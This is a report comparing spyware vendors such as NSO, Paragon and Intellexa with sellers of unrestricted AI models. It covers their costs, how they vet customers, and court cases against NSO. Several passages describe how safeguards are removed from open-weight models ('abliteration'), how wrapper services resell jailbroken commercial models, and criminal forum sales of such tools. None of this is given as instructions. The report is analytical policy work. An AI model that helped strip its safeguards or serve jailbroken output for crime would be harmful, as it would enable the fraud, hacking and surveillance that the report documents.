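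Both results could be right, because the two groups tested different models and the damage may depend on how carefully a model is altered. Someone buying from an anonymous seller can't know how carefully this was done, and may not even know which model they are using.

Many criminals accept weaker models anyway. ReliaQuest, a security company that follows hacking forums, finds that users still jailbreak Claude, Grok and ChatGPT when they want the best answers, but increasingly prefer uncensored open-weight models they can run themselves. The open-weight models give more predictable results, keep requests private and still work if an AI company closes the user's account.

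### Free downloads

Every seller of unrestricted models competes with free ones. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, whose publishers had labelled them with words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's report on Kriminal.

The figure of 22 million is for downloads, not people. One person can download the same file many times, automated systems do so constantly, and publishers choose the labels themselves. Many users want such models for fiction or private conversation and have no interest in crime. Even so, the figure is several thousand times larger than any customer count a paid seller has claimed.

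Removing an open-weight model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but it had become much easier in recent months, NPR reported in May 2026. The companies that released the original models do not know how people are using them.

People still pay for unrestricted models even though free ones exist, for several likely reasons. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so someone has to run them on rented servers. Kriminal's customers also get a ready-made website and tools, and some may not know that free models exist. Free models limit what sellers can charge for a model alone, which is probably why sellers add dossiers, agents and private installations.

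### Costs compared with spyware

A spyware vendor and a model seller have very different costs, which determines how each copes with losing customers. The figures in this table are illustrative and describe two imaginary firms. The model seller's costs do not include pay for its owner.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Spyware vendor | Model seller |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 | 3,000 |
| Payment per customer | $7 million | $240 |
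| Revenue | $70 million | $720,000 |
| Developing the product | $50 million | $5,000 |
| Other costs | $10 million | $288,000 |
| Left over | $10 million | $427,000 |
| Left over after losing a fifth of customers | loss of $4 million | $340,600 |
| Left over after losing four-fifths | loss of $46 million | $81,400 |

The spyware vendor has to keep paying its researchers whether it has ten customers or eight, so losing two governments makes it unprofitable. The model seller's main cost is renting computers to answer requests, here $8 per subscriber per month, and that cost ends when a subscriber leaves. With only 600 subscribers, the seller earns enough to support one person. Even if adapting the model cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the seller would have $36,400 left.

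The least certain assumption is the 3,000 subscribers. No seller has shown that it has that many, and WormGPT's estimated income in 2023 is consistent with only a few hundred subscribers. But the example does not depend much on the number, because a seller with low fixed costs can profit at almost any size.

The seller's development cost is low because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did the expensive work of training the models and then gave them away. NSO, by contrast, has to pay for its own research.

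The product also lasts longer, because no update from Z.ai can disable an altered copy of GLM-5.3 the way WhatsApp's updates disabled NSO's exploits. The copy still falls behind as better models appear, so a seller who wants to keep customers will adapt a newer one, as Abliteration did in October.

Sellers of altered open-weight models have this advantage. A wrapper service such as Kriminal is closer to NSO's position, because its supplier can block the jailbreak or close the account at any time, and the service has to pay for every answer it resells. Markovic cites this as a reason services such as Luciferus can last longer than jailbroken versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

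Heavy use shortens an exploit's life, but a model works just as well however many times it is copied. This helps users but hurts sellers, because a customer who obtains the file can run it without paying again or set up a rival service. A spyware vendor can cut off updates and support to a government that misuses its product, but a seller has no such leverage over a customer who already has the model file.

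Customers can also switch sellers easily. Abliteration's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a programmer can move to it by changing a web address and an access key. In October 2026, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* page offered altered versions of GLM-5.3 from several hosting companies through a single connection. If one company stops responding, the service automatically sends the customer's request to another.

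## Customer vetting in both trades

Someone who wants an unrestricted AI model can sign up for $20 a month and change sellers in minutes. A government agency that wants spyware must sign a contract worth millions with a vendor that will install and maintain the system, so the vendor has a far better chance to find out who the buyer is. NSO and Paragon say they choose customers carefully, yet operators have used their products against journalists and activists.

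A seller can vet customers before a sale, monitor what they do afterwards, and cut off those who break the rules. A car hire firm checks a driving licence before it hands over the keys, and may also have a tracker in the car and a way to disable the engine remotely. A firm that only checks licences won't find out that a customer with a clean record drives dangerously, and a firm that can track the car but not disable the engine can't stop a customer it sees driving dangerously.

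Public arguments about spyware often confuse a vendor's ability to screen customers with its ability to act on misuse. For example, a vendor accused of ignoring misuse replies that it sells only to approved governments, which does not address what it does when those governments misuse the product.

### What NSO promised

NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to state intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries. It adopted a human rights policy in September 2019 and a procedure for checking customers in April 2020. In May 2021, Amnesty International (2021) pointed out that NSO kept citing a multi-step vetting process without publishing details it could have made public. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) gave many of those details a month later, and its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) described a slightly stricter process.

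NSO's compliance staff first give the buyer's country a score from 1 to 100, based on published ratings of matters such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. They then grade the proposed deal from A to D according to the product, the agency, the territory and the length of the contract. A deal graded B in a country that scores 50 counts as moderate risk, for example. NSO won't deal with a country that scores below 25, a threshold it raised from 20 in 2021.

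NSO requires more research for riskier deals, such as a local lawyer's opinion or a report from an outside investigation firm. The chief executive, the general counsel and the head of the client business then decide, and a board committee can veto the sale. In 2023 that committee had five members, including the chief executive and the general counsel. Only one was an independent director, Yuval Karniel, whom NSO had listed as an external adviser in 2021. Israel's defence ministry must also license each sale of Pegasus.

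NSO's customers promise in their contracts to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to obtain approval from an independent authority, and not to target people for their political opinions. NSO can suspend a customer that breaks these terms or refuses to cooperate with an investigation. It also has a "kill switch" that remotely shuts down a customer's whole system and disconnects it from every infected phone, and the customer cannot restart the system.

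| NSO's own figures | Published in 2021 | Published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| Countries it will not sell to | more than 55 | 58 |
| Share of new opportunities refused | about 15%, May 2020 to April 2021 (Pegasus only) | about 10%, from 2021 |
| Value of refused business | more than $300 million in total | more than $80 million a year over three years |
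| Customers cut off after investigations | 5 since 2016 | 6 in two years, some perhaps only suspended |

Nobody outside NSO can check these figures, because the company does not name the customers it refused or cut off. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that the company's January 2026 report no longer included how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated. NSO was trying to enter the American market at the time and described the report as the start of "a new phase of accountability".

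### How the promises held up

Customers approved by NSO used Pegasus against people NSO's contracts are supposed to protect. For *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, Rijtano (2026) interviewed Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish politician who was running the opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. The Central Anticorruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. Brejza said the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television then broadcast altered versions of them to discredit him.

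NSO says Pegasus can't alter anything on a phone. That is compatible with Brejza's account, because an agency can edit messages after copying them, and no safeguard inside Pegasus can prevent that.

Other cases came after NSO adopted its vetting procedure. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that Pegasus infected the phones of at least four young activists in Kazakhstan in 2021. NSO's tools broke into the phones of Mexican human rights defenders in 2022, and Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) links Pegasus abuses in Mexico to two successive governments.

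Country scores are a weak defence against this kind of misuse. Poland belongs to the European Union and Mexico to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2021, NSO tried to reassure its critics by saying that most of its customers came from one of those two groups.

NSO also said in 2021 that allegations of misuse over the previous three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus. That figure excludes victims who never learned they had been targeted. Thousands of devices were infected between 2018 and 2020, so even 0.5% could mean dozens of people.

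NSO reviewed twelve reports of misuse in 2020, eleven of them from external whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups. It judged that seven of the twelve contained too little information or had nothing to do with its system. It investigated the other five and cut off one customer.

In 2023 NSO Group claimed a significant fall in such reports and credited its compliance work, but its published totals don't clearly show one. The company received 39 reports from outside from 2021 through 2023, an average of 13 a year, compared with 11 in 2020. Many of the 39 may date from 2021, when the Pegasus Project brought wide publicity, so reports could have fallen in the next two years. Even then, the fall might only mean that victims and researchers were finding less.

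### What a vendor can see

NSO says it relies on outsiders because it doesn't know whom its customers target. In 2021 it said that it "has no visibility" into the use of Pegasus. But each Pegasus system logs what every operator does, including the identifiers of the phones they attack, and the customer can't alter or delete the log. NSO may read it during an investigation if the customer gives permission. The company's ignorance therefore results from how it designed the product and wrote the contracts.

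NSO has reasons for this arrangement. A police force can't let a foreign company follow its investigations, and a victim gains nothing if NSO's staff can read the stolen messages too. Investigators could use the log to check a complaint without exposing those messages, but only if someone other than the customer has the right to open it.

In December 2025 Inside Story, Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on files leaked from Intellexa. Amnesty International analysed the technical evidence for them. One file recorded a mid-2023 training session for Intellexa's support staff, in which the instructor used TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to a customer's Predator system. The screen listed at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle, Falcon and Lion. When a colleague asked whether this was a test system, the instructor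 replied that it was a live customer environment.

The instructor then browsed the system's logs for half an hour. The logs included a record of a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, listing the link the attackers had used, the phone's IP address and its software versions. Another window showed the login page of the dashboard where a customer chooses targets and views stolen data, with a username already filled in. Amnesty International saw no sign that the customer had approved the connection.

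The recording does not show anyone logging in to that dashboard, and Amnesty International says it can't infer that Intellexa had such access to every customer or at all times. Remote access was probably routine, though. Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty's scans of the internet found seven likely customers around September 2021. A lawyer for Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder, told Haaretz that Dilian had committed no crime and had not operated any cyber system.

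Vendors had long maintained that they could not see into a customer's system after installing it. In 2023 NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor that it was "not privy to the data collected". The Intellexa recording proves that a vendor can keep access after installation, though it does not prove that NSO's statement was false, since the two companies built different systems. A vendor's claim that it could not have known what a customer was doing is therefore a claim about the design of its own system, which investigators can test.

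Intellexa could still argue that it did not know who the target was. The log in the recording showed a phone in Kazakhstan but not the owner's name or profession, and a support engineer looking for faults has no particular reason to ask. This defence is weaker, because the staff could apparently have found out.

A vendor's access to its customers' activity also has legal consequences. Jurre van Bergen, a technologist at Amnesty International, said in a news release quoted by CyberScoop that a vendor directly involved in operating its product could face liability for misuse. A company that reads its customers' logs can stop abuses, but it also creates evidence that it knew about them. This gives vendors a reason not to read the logs, unless the law protects those that do so and act on what they find.

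### Paragon and Italy

Paragon presented itself as the vendor that had solved this problem by choosing better customers. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, its executive chairman, John Fleming, said it licensed its technology to "a select group of global democracies", mainly the United States and its allies. In 2021, an unnamed Paragon executive had told Forbes that authoritarian regimes would never be customers.

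In January 2025 Meta notified about 90 WhatsApp users that spyware had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, whose organisation rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab set out how the Italian government responded. On 6 February the government denied any knowledge of the affair. On 12 February a minister confirmed that Italy was a Paragon customer and said that the systems were still active. Two days later the government announced that it and Paragon had agreed to suspend the systems, and on 19 February it told parliament that everything it had not yet disclosed was classified.

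In June, COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, published a report acknowledging that Italian agencies had used Graphite against the activists. It judged this lawful because of the activists' alleged role in illegal immigration. It found no evidence that anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. Paragon then announced that it had ended its Italian contracts. The company said it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether its system had been used against Cancellato, and that Italy had declined, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*.

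Italy's intelligence coordinators said they had refused a check of Graphite's logs because it would be invasive and they could not verify its scope or method. Their account of how the contract ended also differs from Paragon's. According to COPASIR's report, as quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, the two agencies suspended Graphite on 14 February and later decided to terminate the contract themselves. Public evidence does not settle which side ended the contract, though both agree that it ended after the scandal.

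The Record noted that no spyware maker had ever publicly acknowledged ending a government contract over abuse. NSO had reported cutting off customers in 2021 but did not name them. Paragon's announcement let outsiders compare a vendor's account with the government's for the first time.

Later evidence undermined COPASIR's finding on Cancellato. In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that the editor's phone had been hacked, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). They found nothing linking the attack to the domestic intelligence agency. But the attack and two others took place in the early hours of 14 December 2024, and the prosecutors thought all three might belong to one campaign, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified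 the attacker.

By late April 2026, Paragon was reportedly not cooperating with the prosecutors, according to *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*. The company had offered in 2025 to check the logs, but by April 2026 it had given up the contract that was its only leverage over the customer.

### The argument against relying on sellers

These cases support a broader argument that vetting fails unless someone outside the sale can check it. Sellers profit from questionable buyers, buyers control the evidence of misuse, and a buyer refused by one vendor can go to another.

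NSO's own figures support the claim about profit. The deals it refused on human rights grounds made up about 10% of new opportunities after 2021 but about 35% of their value. If both percentages cover the same applications, the average refused deal was nearly five times as large as the average accepted one. A vendor with high fixed research costs and a few dozen customers will find such deals hard to turn down.

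On the other hand, the same figures suggest that NSO did turn them down, and a good reputation can be worth money too. In late 2024 Israeli news outlets reported that the American investment firm AE Industrial Partners had bought Paragon for at least $500 million upfront. Paragon's promise to be selective presumably helped attract an American buyer. But investors and governments can only reward the appearance of care, because they have no more access to customers' logs than anyone else. Meta's notifications came within a few months of the reported sale.

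Access to evidence is a more serious problem. Citizen Lab notes that Graphite reportedly keeps detailed logs, but stores them on the customer's premises. COPASIR searched the intelligence agencies' own databases for Cancellato's phone number and did not find it. Victims in Spain and Hungary told Rijtano that the authorities had cited national security and refused them even basic information about their surveillance.

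A vendor does not have to prove abuse to cut off a customer who refuses to cooperate with an investigation. NSO Group says such customers face immediate suspension, and Paragon says it left Italy for a similar reason. But somebody first has to raise a suspicion, and in Italy that was Meta, which could see the attacks on its own service.

It is harder to tell how often a buyer goes to another vendor. Kazakhstan, whose government has a record of hacking activists, has used both Pegasus and Predator, which come from different vendors. Italian agencies could find another vendor at home, because Citizen Lab lists eight spyware firms operating from Italy in 2023.

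In November 2026, forensic analysts found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokesperson for the sea rescue group Sea-Watch. *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reported that it was apparently a different product from those used in earlier known attacks on sea rescue activists. This would be expected if a customer had replaced Graphite, but the attacker is unknown, so the case is only weak evidence of a switch.

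Changing vendors is also expensive and slow. An agency that moved to Intellexa, for example, would have to pay a large advance, wait for the hardware and retrain its operators, and would lose access to its current targets in the meantime. A refusal therefore delays a determined government and may deter a poor one. It would have more effect if several leading vendors refused the same buyer.

### What the cut-offs achieved

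NSO said it lost $57 million in revenue from the six customers it cut off most recently, or $9.5 million per customer. That is more than the price of a standard European system, so the cut-offs were probably not merely symbolic. The kill switch also works immediately, whereas a lawsuit takes years.

The six customers NSO cut off were roughly one in ten of its total. NSO had vetted its customers or renewed its checks on them every year, and still found possible systematic misuse in that many. This is a better record than never cutting anyone off, but it also means the checks missed a lot. Since NSO learns of most cases from outsiders, the true proportion could be higher.

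An agency that NSO cuts off still has the messages and photos it copied. NSO's contracts mention deletion as a possible remedy, but the company has described no way of ensuring this happens. NSO also says that confidentiality prevents it from telling victims what it found, or even confirming that a government is a customer. None of the agencies it cut off has been publicly named, so researchers can't find out whether they bought from a rival afterwards.

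In June 2023, the European Parliament asked member states to notify people they had put under surveillance and to give independent bodies access to the data needed to investigate abuse. It also called for an independent laboratory to examine victims' phones. Saskia Bricmont, who served on the inquiry committee, told Rijtano that three years later "nothing has been done". NSO says there are obvious limits to what one company can do to monitor sovereign agencies, and calls for international rules. But its customers might not accept rules that let outsiders read their logs.

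### Abliteration.ai and the anonymous sellers

Abliteration does very little vetting. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks when it launched its unrestricted version of GLM-5.3. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Identity checks would slow those defenders down and be expensive relative to the subscription price. If a check took one hour of a reviewer's time and that hour cost $50, it would use up two and a half months of payments from a customer on the $20 monthly plan.

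Abliteration places few limits on what its models will write. These cover child sexual abuse material and self-harm, and they apply equally to every customer. The company is also working on preventing violence. Its moderation layer lets customers set their own restrictions, which helps a business control what its staff or users ask, but a customer who intends harm can leave them off.

Abliteration is technically much better able to monitor and cut off customers than NSO claims to be. Its models run on servers it controls, so it could inspect requests and close an account the same day. However, the limits it has described apply to the model's answers and not to customers' conduct. Abliteration also deals only indirectly with customers who come through a reseller such as Routeway.

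Sellers on hacking forums vet customers to keep out investigators rather than criminals. The DarkBERT seller, for example, refused the Indiana University researchers but would presumably have sold to an ordinary criminal with cryptocurrency.

The operator of a wrapper service can read every customer's requests and end a subscription at any time. Neither ability protects victims, since the service advertises that it will help with crime. Customers have more reason to worry that the operator can read their requests, because they have to trust an anonymous stranger with evidence of what they are planning. A seller who provides a private installation, as some WormGPT sellers did, probably can't monitor the customer at all.

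### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI combines all three kinds of control in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security specialists. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, to approved defenders only. Everyone else got a version with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. In the spyware trade, the main qualification is being a government agency.

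OpenAI was also working with US agencies to decide who should have access. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the tiered approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Anthropic had offered its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

In June 2026 OpenAI updated a newer model for vetted security companies and researchers, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be more permissive and more capable. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Approved customers mainly gained permission to do more, since their model was not much stronger, at least on that test. The public therefore still depends on the ordinary version's safeguards to prevent misuse by everyone else.

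Because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI rather than the customer holds the evidence of misuse. OpenAI can withdraw access without anyone's consent, and the customer keeps no working copy, though it keeps any exploits the model has already written. OpenAI also has many other customers, so losing a security firm would hurt it far less than losing a government would hurt NSO.

Monitoring gives OpenAI limited information about a customer's intent. An investigator could use a Pegasus log to identify whose phone a customer attacked and check whether the owner was a journalist. But a request to reproduce a flaw in a widely used program looks the same whether it comes from the firm that maintains the program or from an attacker. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the checks it made on customers before granting them access.

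OpenAI's checks became less direct in June, when its new Daybreak Cyber Partner Program let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into services for their own customers. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. OpenAI now vets the vendors, who deal with the clients themselves. Spyware makers lost some control when they sold through resellers in this way, but OpenAI still runs the model and can cut off a partner. Third-party access is already a known risk. In April, Anthropic was investigating whether outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through another company's systems.

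An applicant whom OpenAI rejects can go to Abliteration or download an altered open-weight model for free, which is much easier than replacing Pegasus is for a government that loses it. Rejection still puts the applicant at a disadvantage as long as the best models are available only from companies that vet their customers. ReliaQuest's findings on jailbreaking suggest that criminals notice the difference in quality.

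## Court cases against spyware makers

Sellers have not reliably stopped their customers from misusing spyware, and some victims have filed lawsuits. Suing the government behind an attack is difficult because the victim may live under that government, and states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Most victims who go to court have therefore sued the vendor, usually NSO Group.

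A lawsuit against a spyware maker can fail before any judge considers whether the hacking was legal. The vendor may claim to share its government customer's immunity, or the court may lack authority over a foreign company that attacked a phone abroad. The vendor, a government or even the plaintiff may also want to keep evidence secret.

For *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, Berger (2026) studied US and Israeli court records and interviewed lawyers on both sides. He found only one US case with a ruling on the merits against NSO, and it was brought by WhatsApp rather than by a victim. He also warns that other vendors may be harder to sue than NSO because the public knows much less about them.

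### Immunity borrowed from a customer

WhatsApp sued NSO in a federal court in California in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users that May. It accused NSO of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It also sued for trespass and breach of its terms of service. Some legal experts saw the lawsuit as a publicity exercise that relied too heavily on the terms of service, while others thought it was a fairly simple hacking case.

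NSO argued that because it worked for governments, it should have the same immunity that foreign officials generally have in US courts for what they do in office. Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this argument in July 2020. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*, she held that a private company cannot use sovereign immunity even when it acts as a state's agent. She was also not convinced that NSO had merely followed its customers' directions. She dismissed the trespass claim but let the other three claims proceed.

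The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed in November 2021 that NSO was not immune from the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023. Later that year a federal court in Virginia rejected the same immunity defence in a different lawsuit.

NSO's claim of immunity has not protected it in American courts, but arguing about it took time. WhatsApp's case was more than three years old before the two sides could turn to what NSO had done. Few victims could pay lawyers for that long, as WhatsApp's owner, Meta, did.

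### Which court can hear the case

A US court can judge a foreign company only if the company has a strong enough connection with the place where the court sits, a requirement lawyers call personal jurisdiction. Even then, a judge may dismiss the case if another country's courts are better placed to hear it.

WhatsApp could show a direct connection with California. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court found an NSO server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. Judge Hamilton treated this as breaking into a computer in California, wherever the phones were.

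Journalists at El Faro, an independent Salvadoran news outlet, tried a similar argument. Attackers infected their iPhones with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, often around the publication of major stories. Courthouse News reported that the attacks reached at least 22 of the outlet's 35 employees. El Faro's co-founder Carlos Dada and his colleagues sued NSO in November 2022. They filed in California because Apple is based there and they said NSO had attacked them through Apple's servers. They asked the court to order NSO to return and delete the stolen data and to name the customers who had ordered the attacks.

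In March 2024, a US district court dismissed a lawsuit by journalists against the spyware maker NSO Group, calling it "entirely foreign" and better suited to Israel. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in July 2025 because the judge had given too little weight to the plaintiffs' choice of court, given that two of them live in the United States and one is a US citizen. On 30 September 2026 the district court dismissed it again for lack of personal jurisdiction, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. Nearly four years after the case began, no court has considered whether NSO broke the law in attacking them.

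Other individuals have had mixed results in US courts, and much has depended on where they were when the attack took place.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Plaintiff's location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francesco Corallo, businessman | NSO and Apple | Sint Maarten, in the Caribbean | dismissed, September 2024 |
| Carlos Dada and colleagues | NSO | mainly El Salvador | dismissed, September 2026 |
| Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, widow of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi | NSO | Virginia, by her account | dismissed; appeals court agreed, May 2025 |
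| Loujain Alhathloul, Saudi activist | DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and individuals | in the US during an attack | cleared to go ahead, August 2025 |

Khashoggi lost although she said she had lived in Virginia. The appeals judges found her complaint too vague about where she lived and for how long. They also found that it did not adequately claim that NSO, rather than Saudi or Emirati officials, had targeted her.

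Alhathloul had also lost at first. In a ruling quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge held that a foreign hacker who uses Apple's American servers has not aimed at the United States, because Apple chose where to put the servers. In the later *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the court accepted jurisdiction because she had been in the United States during an alleged attack and the defendants had other American connections.

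A good argument for that limit is that almost any attack on an iPhone passes through Apple's systems, so without it, a Californian court could end up judging disputes between foreigners about events in any country. Microsoft, Google and other companies argued against the limit in support of El Faro, saying that the United States has its own interest in protecting American technology firms from hackers.

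Current law helps companies whose servers are used in spyware attacks more than the people whose phones are attacked. Apple and El Faro both sued NSO over Pegasus attacks through Apple's servers. In January 2024 the Californian court refused to send Apple's case to Israel, but two months later it dismissed El Faro's.

American judges have often pointed victims to Israeli courts instead. Berger found four Israeli cases against NSO or its export licences, none of which had helped the people who brought them. In July 2020, a year before the Pegasus Project, a judge in Tel Aviv refused to revoke NSO's licence and praised the defence ministry's sensitivity to human rights. A lawsuit by Mexican journalists is on hold. Another, filed in 2018 by Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident close to Jamal Khashoggi, had still not got past the exchange of documents when Berger interviewed his lawyer, Alaa Mahajna,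 in 2025. "Ordinary people cannot handle lawsuits like this," Mahajna said.

Courts have sealed most of these records, so Berger does not rule out that Israeli courts could provide a remedy. But a victim deciding whether to spend years on a case there has little reason for optimism.

### Evidence that both sides want to hide

The best evidence of how an attack worked is often the vendor's own code and records. NSO told the Californian court that much of what WhatsApp wanted, including Pegasus's code, was a state secret that it could not legally hand over in the United States. WhatsApp's law firm, Davis Polk, says it had to win that dispute before it could get documents and testimony.

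Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer who has reportedly represented NSO in Israel, told Berger that a vendor sued in America is in an impossible position. It can obey Israeli secrecy rules and lose the case, or defend itself with classified information and damage its relations with the Israeli government. This is a real problem, but the vendor accepted it by choosing to sell a product that its government classifies. If secrecy were a complete defence, a state could protect any vendor by declaring its records secret.

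Governments can block other countries' investigators too. A brief by Access Now (2026) and ten other groups in the WhatsApp appeal cites an El País report that Israel had blocked a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus.

Technology companies also have secrets to protect, which led Apple to drop its lawsuit against NSO. Apple sued in November 2021 over FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that NSO had used against iPhones, and relied partly on Citizen Lab's technical findings. It won a dispute over where the case would be heard and began exchanging evidence with NSO. In September 2024 it asked to drop the lawsuit, saying that continuing risked exposing "vital security information" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple also said that NSO had become much weaker and no longer posed a substantial threat to its software. The judge granted the request in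 November without ruling on whether NSO had broken the law.

### What WhatsApp won

On 20 December 2024 Hamilton found NSO liable on all three remaining claims without a trial, because she considered the important facts undisputed. A year later she explained that NSO had gone far beyond its permitted use of WhatsApp by reverse-engineering the app to learn how it worked, then using that knowledge to build a way to install spyware.

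A jury then only had to decide how much NSO should pay. After a six-day trial in May 2025, it awarded $444,719 in compensatory damages, the full amount WhatsApp had requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Davis Polk's *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*. The punitive award was about 376 times the compensatory one.

US courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensatory damages. Hamilton applied that ratio on 17 October 2025, which produced the final judgment:

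- Compensatory damages: $444,719
- Punitive damages: 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471
- Total: $4,447,190

Courts can allow a higher ratio when a defendant's conduct is "particularly egregious". Hamilton wrote that there had been too few cases about illegal surveillance in the smartphone era for her to reach that conclusion, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. She added that other courts might later. WhatsApp accepted the smaller sum.

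On the same day, Hamilton issued a permanent injunction, a court order that NSO must obey indefinitely. NSO may not make, use or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or open WhatsApp accounts, directly or through others, without WhatsApp's written permission. It must also destroy code that depends on WhatsApp and delete the data it took. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". Violating the injunction could bring further penalties for contempt of court.

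The injunction covers WhatsApp but not Meta's other products, and it does not bind the governments that use Pegasus. The exclusion of governments may be hard to apply, because NSO opens messaging accounts on its customers' behalf. If a government agent sends a malicious link from an ordinary WhatsApp account, WhatsApp has to show that NSO was involved before it can complain of a breach.

In November 2025, NSO appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages. The next month Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to succeed on liability. NSO was still filing arguments in August 2026, when it also asked the appeals court to cancel an award of legal fees if the court reversed any other part of the judgment, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). The Ninth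 Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The failed contempt motion

In June 2026 WhatsApp told Hamilton that NSO had broken the injunction. WhatsApp said it had stopped attempts to trick users into opening malicious links, and published three web domains the attackers had used. Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, said he had also found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts in their registration, devices and connections to known NSO systems.

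Blaich did not give the court the details behind these comparisons, because WhatsApp feared that NSO and other vendors would use them to avoid detection. For example, if WhatsApp recognised a vendor by the order in which the vendor's staff change the settings on a new account, the staff could change that order once they learned this, and WhatsApp would lose its warning of later attacks.

NSO said that WhatsApp had not adequately linked the activity to it. WhatsApp replied that NSO deliberately hides the link by using anonymous systems, and was now relying on the resulting uncertainty as a defence, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026).

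On 16 October 2026, Hamilton refused to find NSO in contempt, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil claim. WhatsApp's evidence rested on one employee's statement, which neither Hamilton nor NSO could check. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence.

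Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring platforms to reveal their methods would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That goes too far, because WhatsApp did prove the 2019 attack, but courts have so far been better at punishing old attacks than at stopping new ones. WhatsApp had already stopped the 2019 attack by the time it proved its case, so explaining the attack was less risky, and it also obtained NSO's own documents and sworn testimony. In 2026 it was describing methods it still relied on.

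Hamilton's decision is still easy to defend, because a judge who punished a company on evidence it could not examine would be taking its opponent's word. Courts can keep evidence from the public and sometimes restrict it to outside lawyers and independent experts, who could test Blaich's comparisons without showing them to NSO's engineers. No such arrangement is perfectly safe, but WhatsApp may need one to enforce the injunction.

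### Suing the government instead

A victim in Britain may now have a better chance of suing the state behind an attack than El Faro has had of suing the vendor in an American court. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in the UK, say that people acting for Bahrain infected their computers with FinFisher, a German-made spyware, in 2011. They say they suffered psychiatric harm when they learned of it in 2014.

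On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that Bahrain was not immune from a spyware claim. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Professor Philippa Webb KC represents claimants* (2026) calls this the first such ruling by a leading national court.

The UK Supreme Court case *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) depended on the State Immunity Act 1978, which lets people sue a foreign state for injury caused by "an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain's agents were probably abroad, and the spyware ran through a server in Bahrain. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain. They compared this to an explosion, which would violate British territory just as much if a foreign state caused it with a remotely controlled drone.

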